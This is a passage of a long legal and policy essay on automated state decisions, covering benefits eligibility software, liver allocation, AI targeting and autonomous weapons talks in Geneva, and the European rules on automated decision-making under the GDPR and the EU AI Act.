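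Tennessee's Medicaid eligibility system, which the consulting company Deloitte built for more than 400 million dollars, sometimes failed to load information correctly, placed people in the wrong household or overlooked a category under which they still qualified. The errors surfaced through a class action that began in 2020, *A.M.C. v. Smith*. In his 2024 ruling, the federal judge Waverly Crenshaw wrote that getting Medicaid to which one is entitled "should not require luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering". He found that the state had broken Medicaid law and violated due process by ending people's cover without checking every ground on which they might qualify, and without giving them an adequate chance to contest the result.

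*Goldberg v. Kelly* had required states to give notice and a hearing before stopping welfare payments, and federal Medicaid rules contain similar protections. These states therefore already had a duty to provide most of the missing protections. But the courts could enforce that duty only after someone sued, and severely ill people are among the least able to sue. The Contrarian describes how Robert Austin, a father living in his car in Texas, could not reach anyone able to explain why the state had refused his family the food stamps and Medicaid they qualified for. Legal aid lawyers traced the refusals to another system built by Deloitte.

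### Who should receive a liver?

Britain's liver allocation score is a harder case because it may work exactly as its designers intended and still seem unfair. Since 2018, the National Health Service has offered most livers donated after brain death through a national scheme. For each liver, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for adults on the main waiting list, using 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The score is the patient's expected survival over the next five years with that liver, minus their expected survival without it. The patient with the largest gain usually receives the offer.

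The formula counts only the first five years, which can work against younger patients. In a hypothetical case, a patient of 30 might be expected to live for 3.5 of those years without a transplant and 4.7 with one, a gain of 1.2 years. A patient of 65 might be expected to live for 2.5 and 4.3, a gain of 1.8, and would rank higher. Over 20 years, the younger patient might gain 12 years and the older one seven, which would reverse the order.

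Sarah Meredith, 31, was gravely ill, but her score was too low for her to be offered a liver. Big Brother Watch's *Computer says no* (2025) reports that her family campaigned for four years before surgeons in Cambridge allocated her a liver directly, without the computer. The campaign group objects that patients did not know about the score and could not appeal against it. Its claim that the process involved no people goes too far, because doctors decide who joins the list and surgeons can decline a liver they consider unsuitable for their patient. But neither can move a patient up the national ranking when the score seems wrong.

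NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, defends it as a way to save more lives overall and has reported fewer deaths on the waiting list since it began. Younger patients often survive longer without a transplant, so a rule that gives priority to people in immediate danger will justifiably rank some of them lower. Predictions over 20 years would also be less reliable than predictions over five. Both points support using a short period, but five years is not the only reasonable choice. How much a young person's later years should count is a moral judgement, and patients and the public should be able to see and challenge it. Anyone deciding an individual appeal would also need to consider the patient who would lose the liver if it succeeded.

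### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa used automated checks to decide who could receive the Social Relief of Distress grant, which it introduced in May 2020 for people with little or no income. The grant now pays 370 rand (about 23 US dollars) a month, well below the country's food poverty line.

From April 2022, applicants could apply only online, and the agency often treated automated checks of bank accounts and government databases as conclusive. Mark Gaffley, a legal scholar, explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that the program could count any bank deposit as income. A loan or money received for someone else could therefore disqualify a person. The number of recipients fell from 16 million to 5.6 million in 2022. The income rules also changed during that period, so the automated checks do not explain the whole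 fall.

Appeals were also online only, and applicants could not submit new evidence. A woman whose brother had lent her money for food could not explain the deposit to anyone with the power to correct the decision. A research institute and a civil society group sued in 2023. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal listed the case for 25 August 2026. Gaffley thinks the ruling still allows automation, but that agencies must monitor such programs for compliance with the constitution.

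### Medicare's WISeR programme

On 1 January 2026, Medicare, the American public health insurance for older and disabled people, began a trial called WISeR in six states. Private contractors use AI to check requests for certain treatments that the government considers prone to waste or misuse, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee operations. Doctors can request approval before treatment. If they do not, the contractor reviews the claim before Medicare pays. The trial excludes emergency care and treatment for patients staying in hospital.

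The rules allow software to support an approval, but a qualified human clinician must review the case before the contractor refuses a request. A doctor can resubmit a refused request with more information, and the usual Medicare appeals apply to refused claims. This procedure is better than Michigan's, where failing to respond could lead directly to a finding of fraud.

The way contractors are paid weakens the protection. They receive a share of the money that Medicare saves when they prevent spending on care that does not meet its rules, although the government also measures the quality of their work and can adjust their pay. The clinician who reviews a refusal therefore works for a company that usually earns more when it refuses more. The company has reason to set heavy workloads and to prefer software that sends many requests towards refusal, though this does not show that any clinician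 has made a dishonest decision.

The trial is too recent for a full evaluation. A fall in spending would not by itself show success, because spending also falls when patients give up on treatment they need after a refusal. A useful evaluation would track how many refusals doctors or judges later reversed, how long patients waited, and what happened to those who did not try again. It would also have independent clinicians review a random sample of refusals, because the reversal rate leaves out patients who never challenged theirs.

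### The case for automation

Most of these failures came to light through lawsuits or press coverage. A program that pays the right pension every month attracts neither, so the cases show how automation can fail but not how often it does. Human procedures also cause harm that few people notice. A claimant who waits two months for an overworked official may go without food, and two officials may decide differently on the same facts. A program can process a simple claim within seconds and apply the same rule to everyone, provided that the rule and the data are right.

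Automation may most help people who would never have made a claim. Some do not know that they qualify, and others cannot manage the form or feel ashamed to ask. In the United States, schools use benefit records to give children from households on food stamps free meals without a separate application. Estonia uses its population register to identify new parents and offer them family benefits without waiting for a claim.

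Automatic approval can still go wrong when the software fails to approve someone who qualifies. American states must try to renew a person's Medicaid from existing records before asking for more documents. In 2023, federal officials found that systems in about 30 states had assessed families as a unit, although a child can qualify when a parent does not. Some children lost coverage because the software could not renew the whole family. The states restored coverage to about half a million people, most of them children.

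### Automatic approval and human refusal

A program that can approve claims but not refuse them keeps much of the speed of automation and reduces the danger of wrongful refusals. It sends every claim it does not approve to an official, including cases with missing data, conflicting records or a failure to reply. Existing payments continue until the official decides. Under this design, Robodebt's program could have found the discrepancy in the woman's income, but only an officer could have raised the debt.

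Suppose 1,000 people apply for a benefit and an official needs half an hour for each case, or 500 hours in all. If a program can safely approve 700, officials could spend a full hour on each of the remaining 300 and still save 200 hours. But the agency would have to spend some of the time saved on those remaining cases. If it dismisses so many staff that each official has only a few minutes per case, they will sign refusals that the program has in effect made.

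Officials may also come to assume that anyone the program did not approve is ineligible. Mixing in unmarked cases that the program would have approved can reduce this risk, as in the Dutch euthanasia reviews. The agency should set a time limit for decisions, because a six-month wait has much the same effect on a hungry person as a refusal. No one checks approvals individually under this design, so auditors need to examine a random sample of them to find wrongful ones.

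Having a person examine every refusal suits income support, where wrongful refusals do more harm than wrongful approvals. For assisted death, a person would have to examine every approval instead. Neither design can settle who gets a liver, because giving it to one patient denies it to all the others.

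## What human control and what review apply when a state uses lethal force?

The state gives no notice, reasons or hearing to a person it is about to shoot. Police may have only seconds to respond to the danger that could justify a shot. In war, a warning would usually let the target escape or fire first. The law of war also lets soldiers attack enemy fighters because they are fighters, whatever each has done, so there is no charge for a hearing to decide.

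Legal rules, the judgement of a commander or police officer, and a later investigation take the place of a hearing. The rules settle in advance whom the state may attack and by what means. The commander or officer then applies them, usually with incomplete information, and the investigation comes too late to help the person killed.

### *McCann* and the planning of an operation

Human rights law governs force in policing. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, state agents may kill only when absolutely necessary, for example to protect someone from violence. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights applied this standard to an operation in Gibraltar in March 1988, in which British soldiers supporting the police killed three members of the Irish Republican Army.

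The authorities expected a bomb attack. Their officers told the soldiers that three suspects had parked a car bomb and could set it off with a hidden remote control. When the suspects made sudden movements, the soldiers shot them at close range. None of the three had a weapon or a detonator, and there was no bomb in the car.

The Court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to shoot. But it held by ten votes to nine that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life. The authorities had let the suspects into Gibraltar when they could have stopped them at the border, and had not allowed enough for mistakes in their intelligence. They had also presented working hypotheses to the soldiers as certainties, which made the shooting almost unavoidable.

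The same thing can happen when the information comes from software. A soldier who hears that a target is certain cannot allow for an error rate that nobody has mentioned, so having a person pull the trigger offers little protection against a mistake made earlier.

*McCann* also established that the right to life requires an effective official investigation when state agents kill. The Court considered the Gibraltar inquest, which had heard 79 witnesses over 19 days, to be adequate, although its jury had found the killings lawful. In later cases, the Court required investigators to be independent of the people involved, to work promptly and to let the victim's family take part.

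### Targeted killing and due process

The rules are looser in armed conflict, where attackers do not have to show that a particular fighter is about to hurt anyone. International humanitarian law, the law of war, still requires them to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and take feasible precautions.

In December 2006, Israel's Supreme Court ruled on the government's policy of killing members of Palestinian armed groups. Aharon Barak, who wrote the main opinion, held that civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, but that the army may attack them only under certain conditions. The army must have thoroughly verified information about the person's identity and activities, and it carries a heavy burden of proof. It must arrest the person instead if that is feasible.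 The expected harm to bystanders must be proportionate. After each attack, an independent investigation must examine whether the army identified the right person and what happened, and innocent people who were harmed may be due compensation.

These conditions follow due process in placing the burden of proof on the army and requiring an independent reviewer, but nobody represents the target before the attack.

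The US government has defended a review procedure that takes place entirely within the executive branch. In September 2011, an American drone strike in Yemen killed Anwar al-Awlaki, a US citizen whom officials accused of planning attacks for al-Qaeda. In a speech in March 2012, Attorney General Eric Holder argued that the Constitution guarantees "due process, not judicial process". He said the government could lawfully kill a citizen who was a senior al-Qaeda leader abroad if a careful review had found that the person posed an imminent threat, that capture was not feasible, and that the operation would comply with the law of war.

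The Justice Department relied on the three factors of *Mathews v. Eldridge*. It acknowledged that a citizen's interest in his life is as strong as any, but weighed this against the government's interest in protecting other people, and argued that judges are badly placed to supervise such decisions. The argument is weakest on the risk of error. Unlike George Eldridge, al-Awlaki could not contest the evidence or undo the result. The officials who judged whether a threat was imminent also used a broad definition that did not require evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future.

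The courts did not decide whether killing al-Awlaki was lawful. His father sued before the killing, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 2010, partly because the judge considered such decisions a matter for the elected branches. After the killing, the family sued for damages. In 2014 another judge accepted that they had a plausible due process claim but held that the law gave them no remedy.

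Internal review can also fail when several people take part. On 29 August 2021, American forces followed a white car around Kabul for about eight hours, concluded that it carried a bomb and destroyed it, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver worked for an American aid group. The Pentagon defended the strike until The New York Times reconstructed the driver's day from camera footage and interviews. The Pentagon then admitted the mistake but disciplined nobody.

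### Proposing a target and attacking it

Some decision-support systems search intelligence data and propose people or buildings to attack, and a person then decides whether to attack them. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets by itself, using its sensors and a stored description of what to hit. The person who activated it may not know which target it will strike, or when and where.

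A drone that a pilot flies by remote control is not autonomous in this sense, and some autonomous weapons use no AI. Campaigners also distinguish autonomous weapons from military AI more broadly. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) mentions autonomous weapons on the battlefield in Ukraine, but treats reports about American operations in Iran and Israeli operations in Gaza as examples of the broader category. Public information is often not enough to tell how much a person contributed to a particular attack.

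### Lavender

The best-known allegations about a system that proposes targets concern Lavender. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published an article by Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers involved in the war in Gaza. The officers said Lavender scored people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled that of known militants, and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants.

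The officers said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names, found about 90 per cent of them correct and then given sweeping approval to use the lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. The system reportedly marked some people by mistake, including police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants and men who shared a militant's name. The officers also said that commanders accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one junior militant, and that the army often bombed such men at home.

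The Israeli military denied this account. It said it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to make sure it met the conditions of international law and the military's own orders.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because a database that cross-references sources can still produce a list of names, and officers under pressure may not follow their orders. The main dispute is over how analysts used the list. If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked wrongly, and confirming that a target was male would have caught almost none of those errors. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could have gone through the whole list in about 206 hours. At ten minutes per name, the review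 would have taken about 6,200 hours, or roughly eight weeks for 20 officers, and ten minutes might still have been too little to verify a man's identity and role. By the officers' account, reviewers lacked the time for meaningful review, and the army failed to meet Barak's requirement of thorough verification.

Later reporting provides good evidence for the high casualty limits. In December 2024 The New York Times, which had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged that it had changed its rules after the Hamas attack that day but maintained that it acted lawfully. The figures for review time and error have much weaker support, mainly the word of anonymous officers. Checking them independently would require the army's logs of who approved each target and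 how long each approval took.

### Directive 3000.09

The US Defense Department issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. A commander may exercise that judgment by deciding to launch a weapon against a certain type of target, in a certain area and for a limited time.

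Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. The officials consider whether the weapon has passed realistic tests and whether its operators can understand it. Some human-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden attack are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the requirement when the military need is urgent.

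This procedure resembles the systematic checking that Citron wanted for benefits software, and it can reveal faults that no operator would notice in a single attack. But the officials review a type of weapon, perhaps years before it kills anyone, so they cannot know whether a particular person is trying to surrender.

Because the directive is internal policy, the department can change it without asking Congress. The January 2023 version was still current in February 2026, when OpenAI cited it in an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon.

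### Anthropic and the Pentagon

That agreement followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude language models. Anthropic already had a military contract worth up to $200 million. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but argued that current AI models were too unreliable to power them and that proper safeguards did not yet exist.

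The Pentagon replied that it did not want to develop weapons that worked without human involvement, and that a private supplier should not decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. If so, the two sides disagreed less about what the military would do that year than about who could set the limit. The Pentagon has a point that elected governments should make such decisions, and a company can also abandon its principles or lose the contract to a competitor. But the Pentagon was asking Anthropic to rely on a policy that the department could rewrite alone, whereas a contract would have bound the department even if it later changed its directive.

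On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts military contractors' use of its products. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case. Neither court decided how much human control a weapon needs.

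### The text agreed in Geneva

States have discussed that question for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work and 30 days of formal meetings. The report contains elements for a possible future agreement but is not binding.

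The report's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. In a United Nations transcript of the final day, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained an exception for a "specific group of targets" that the people planning an attack have chosen. On his reading, a weapon that a commander sends against a particular column of tanks could fall outside the definition, while one that searches an area for anything matching the description of a tank would fall within it.

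The wording on human control took longer. CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026), an earlier draft, referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", while the final report refers to "control and human judgment". Speakers in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate, thought this small change affected the meaning. Israel's delegate feared that readers would take the older phrase to require continuous human control of a weapon while it operates. The British delegate argued that people are only one source of control, alongside technical limits and military procedures, but that humans must still make the legal judgements.

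Ireland had proposed that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore objected that air defences may face missiles only seconds away, too late for anyone to intervene usefully. The delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, took a middle position, saying that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack but does not always require direct control over the weapon itself. Bangladesh accepted that control could be direct or indirect, but warned that human involvement must not become "merely remote or procedural".

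After the change, a commander can apparently meet the requirement before an attack by limiting its targets, area and duration. Turkey stated on the record that it saw no new legal standard in the phrase and no need for constant direct control. This is close to the American directive, and The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that Washington had sought flexibility on this point. The text therefore requires human judgement about an attack, but probably not about each person the weapon strikes.

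Other safeguards disappeared in the last days. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that removed references to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Losing the reference to predictability is the most serious for human control, because a commander cannot sensibly limit a weapon's effects without knowing how it will behave. However, In den Bosch told a later meeting, recorded in United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that the measures for reducing risk are still based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects.

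### What the Red Cross wants

The ICRC welcomed the July draft as a basis for negotiations but wanted two further rules. One, proposed in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The law protects wounded or surrendering fighters from attack, and the ICRC could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not create a serious risk of violating that protection.

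The second rule would limit other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A tank stays a military target, but a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry families in the afternoon. A commander's decision to attack the bus may be out of date if the weapon finds it several hours later.

The ICRC also warned that police forces might adopt weapons built to target people in war. Police use of these weapons would have to satisfy the much stricter rules of human rights law, including the rule that force is a last resort. A weapon that fires when its sensor detects a person does so without any attempt at arrest. The final text contains neither of the ICRC's rules.

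### For and against a binding treaty

Supporters of a treaty argue that general rules leave too much to each government. Austria wants to avoid a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations", and Panama says human control is necessary to establish who is legally responsible when the use of a weapon results in a violation. The UN human rights office fears that unless states prohibit weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals will acquire them.

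Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. Its delegate said existing law applies in full, autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, and each state should choose its own form of human control. India wants rules to keep pace with the technology without stigmatising it or impeding legitimate research, and stresses that states face different security conditions. Turkey does not want to share source code or training data. The US delegation asked for more time to work out how existing rules apply and when states must review a weapon they have modified.

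Existing law does apply to every attack, and a more accurate weapon could spare civilians, but only if it proves more accurate in real fighting. The weak point in the opponents' case is that the general rules leave so much undecided. They do not limit how large an area an autonomous weapon may search or for how long, so two governments could accept the same rules and build very different weapons. Even the draft that the ICRC praised set no such limits.

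The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention had to decide what to do with the experts' text. Decisions there require consensus, so one country can block them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Diplomats also named Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as opponents of binding rules. France suggested combining binding and non-binding parts.

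Early on 21 November 2026, the conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The experts may recommend making the instrument a binding protocol or something weaker. According to Anews, the ICRC regretted the outcome and pointed out that in October 163 states had supported a call for negotiations at the United Nations.

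Negotiations can start despite the consensus rule. Stop Killer Robots explains that under Article 8 of the Convention, a majority of the parties (now 65 states) can have the UN Secretary-General convene a negotiating conference. By September, 70 parties had said they were ready to negotiate. But a protocol binds only the states that accept it, and several of the countries most likely to build the weapons resisted one in November.

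## What do European and British law require of automated decisions?

Governments have not agreed on binding limits for autonomous weapons, but European countries have restricted automated decisions about civilians for decades. France adopted a rule in 1978, and a 1995 European directive required every member state to have one. The main provision today is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It covers companies and most public bodies, including benefits agencies and hospitals. Police forces and prisons follow a separate law, and national security falls outside the GDPR.

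### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, the use of personal data to assess or predict things such as a person's health, reliability or behaviour. Under guidelines from the European data protection authorities, the refusal of child or housing benefit is a legal effect, and decisions about access to health services are similarly significant. Article 22 applies regardless of how advanced the program is, so it would have applied to Robodebt's simple averaging as well as to a language model.

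The authorities read the phrase "right not to be subject" as a ban on automated decisions, though it could mean only that people may object to them. The EU Court of Justice agreed with the authorities in 2023. Under a ban, an organisation breaks the law even if nobody complains, which protects people who do not know that a program decided their case.

An organisation cannot escape the ban by having an employee approve whatever the program produces. According to the guidelines, the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines set no minimum time for this review.

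The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Public agencies mostly rely on authorisation by law. Since 2017, for example, German law has let social security offices issue fully automated decisions when there is no reason for an official to handle the case individually. If a claimant reports an important fact that the automated procedure would miss, the office must take it into account.

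When a decision is based on a contract or consent, Article 22 guarantees the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. This minimum does not apply to decisions authorised by law, where the legislature chooses the safeguards. People subject to state decisions therefore depend heavily on how well their own parliament has drafted the law.

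Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnic origin or religion. An organisation may use such data in a solely automated decision only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it needs suitable safeguards in both cases.

Article 22 does not require human intervention before a decision takes effect, which is a weakness when the decision cannot be undone. An agency acting under an exception may be able to stop a payment first and let the recipient request human review afterwards, the order that the U.S. Supreme Court rejected in *Goldberg v. Kelly*. The consent exception is more troubling for assisted death, because a patient could explicitly consent to an automated approval. A right to request human review would not reliably prevent a wrongful death, so the laws on assisted dying must provide the protection.

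### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused one applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and explained its method in general terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision and that it had only supplied information.

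The EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held in case C-634/21 that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If the bank alone were treated as making the decision, the applicant would have had to ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank did not know how SCHUFA calculated its scores. SCHUFA knew but would have had no duty to explain.

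The judgment concerned credit, but its reasoning could also apply to a public agency that buys risk scores from a contractor and refuses nearly everyone below a threshold. The Court did not set a percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong. A court would need to know how often officials agreed with the score, what other evidence they read, and what they decided when that evidence contradicted the score. A high rate of agreement would not be enough to show strong reliance, because careful officials might agree with an accurate score.

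### What counts as an explanation

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The EU Court of Justice explained what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract after an automated credit check. An Austrian court had already ordered the credit assessment company to explain the check, but the customer still could not find out how that company had used the data.

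The Court held that the company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that a company could tell the person how much a change in the data would have changed the result. For instance, a benefits agency might tell a claimant that its program counted a deposit of 600 euros as income and would have continued her payments if the deposit had been below 200 euros. She could then show that the deposit was a loan rather than income.

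An organisation cannot refuse to explain an automated decision simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides what the person may see. Eric Loomis had no comparable way to get his COMPAS score examined. But explaining one person's result does not replace the wider testing that the Canadian court expected in *Ewert*.

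### Uber's automatic deactivations

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros on 17 August 2026, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The fine is the largest so far for breaking the ban on automated decisions. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. A French human rights group took the complaints to CNIL, the French authority, which worked with its Dutch counterpart because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

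Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare. It also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, in some cases permanently. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that these deactivations counted as automated because of the "complete absence of human intervention". The effect was significant because a blocked driver could not earn money through Uber.

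Uber disputes part of this account and has appealed. In Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company denied ever automating permanent deactivations and said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out the fraud suspensions, so it does not show how many drivers the software affected.

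Uber said its policies included human reviews and a chance to dispute a suspension, but a review that starts after a driver has lost access does not involve a person in the original decision. The authority's approach to these temporary blocks matters for benefits because a claimant whose payments stop for three weeks while an office checks a data match is in a similar position.

The authority found no human involvement in these deactivations, so it did not have to decide how much would have been enough. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal faced that question in 2023, in cases brought by other drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud. Uber said its staff had assessed the evidence, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic because the company had not shown that they made a real assessment. An organisation that relies on human review therefore needs records of what its reviewers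 examined and how they reached their conclusions.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The Commission wanted to replace the right with a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It also wanted an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Under the existing guidelines, which are stricter, automation is unnecessary if an effective and less intrusive method is available.

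The three exceptions would have stayed. But judges usually interpret exceptions to a ban narrowly, and might interpret the conditions of a permission more generously. The change to the contract exception would mainly have helped lenders, insurers and employers, because the state does not normally end someone's benefits or refuse parole under a contract.

Member states initially resisted. The first draft from the Council of the EU, where their governments negotiate, would have kept the ban, according to the German report *Datenschutz-Reform*. The digital rights group EDRi welcomed this in *The Digital Omnibus*. Part of the Commission's idea then returned in the Council's draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Its introductory notes again describe a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but add that an organisation may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human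 could take it. If several automated methods work equally well, the organisation should use the least intrusive.

Two European Parliament committees published a joint draft in June that largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, published the next day, lists the position's main changes, including those on AI training and cookies, but does not mention Article 22. Negotiations can begin only when Parliament has adopted its own position, and the current Article 22 applies until the two institutions agree on a new text.

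### Police, prisons and the French courts

When the state investigates crimes or carries out sentences, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 applies instead of the GDPR. Article 11 requires each member state to ban solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decisions and provides appropriate safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. The article makes no exception for consent, which is sensible because a suspect or prisoner can seldom refuse freely. The directive also forbids profiling that leads to discrimination on grounds such as ethnic origin or religion.

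The directive guarantees less than the GDPR. Its introductory notes mention an explanation and a chance to challenge the decision, but the article guarantees only human intervention. A country could therefore let software refuse parole if its parliament authorised this and a prisoner could ask for a person to intervene. Louisiana's practice of denying parole hearings based on a score alone would need such a law in Europe, and the prisoner would need access to someone with the power to disregard the score.

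In June 2022, the EU Court of Justice set stricter limits on software that authorities use, under another directive, to screen air passengers' data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. The Court ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review, partly because a passenger might never be able to find out why the program had selected him. It also emphasised the existing requirement that officials check each match individually. The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019 these checks had cleared at least five out of every six people the software identified, who could otherwise have faced further measures by mistake.

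France goes further for its courts. Under Article 47 of its data protection law, no court decision that involves assessing a person's behaviour may be based on automated processing intended to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. The rule does not contain the word "solely", so a French judge could not treat a personality score as one reason among several, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court arguably allowed in *Loomis*. French judges also decide on parole, so the rule protects prisoners who ask for release. It does not clearly cover a program that summarises the evidence without evaluating anyone's personality.

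The same article lets French agencies automate administrative decisions if they use no sensitive data and can explain in detail how the program treated the person's case. But they may not decide an administrative appeal by automated processing alone. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council added that an agency may not rely solely on a program that can revise its own rules without the agency's control. These rules are a sensible model for benefits because they allow quick routine decisions and guarantee that a person hears the appeal. However, they do not by themselves keep payments going until the appeal is decided.

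### What the EU AI Act adds

Article 22 applies only if a program decides alone. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, also covers systems that advise a human. Its main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk because of their intended use.

In public benefits, the high-risk list includes systems that agencies use to judge whether people qualify for essential assistance or healthcare, and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. It also covers software that prioritises emergency calls or patients in emergency care. In policing, it includes tools that assess the reliability of evidence or the risk that someone will offend again. Using profiling or personality traits alone to predict that a person will commit a crime has been illegal since February 2025. In the courts, the list covers AI that helps judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case, but not purely administrative help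 such as removing names from judgments.

According to a recital on the courts, AI may support judges but should not replace them, and the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals guide interpretation but do not create a separate ban, so the Act's binding text is less firm on this point than French law.

Article 14 sets out what human oversight of a high-risk system requires. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

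- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

These abilities matter little if the overseer is responsible for thousands of decisions an hour. The Act requires oversight to suit the risks and context, but it does not generally require a person to review each result before it takes effect. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for police and border authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

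Public bodies that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must keep the system's logs for at least six months. They must register their use of the system in an EU database, although police and migration authorities register in a section closed to the public. They must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, subject to special rules for law enforcement.

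Most public bodies must assess such a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must set out who may be harmed, how human oversight will work and what people can do if something goes wrong. The assessment depends on the agency's honesty, which was lacking in Robodebt.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must explain its main elements and what part the system played. Unlike the right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, this one covers decisions that a person formally made with a program's help. Other EU or national laws can restrict it, which may limit its value in criminal cases.

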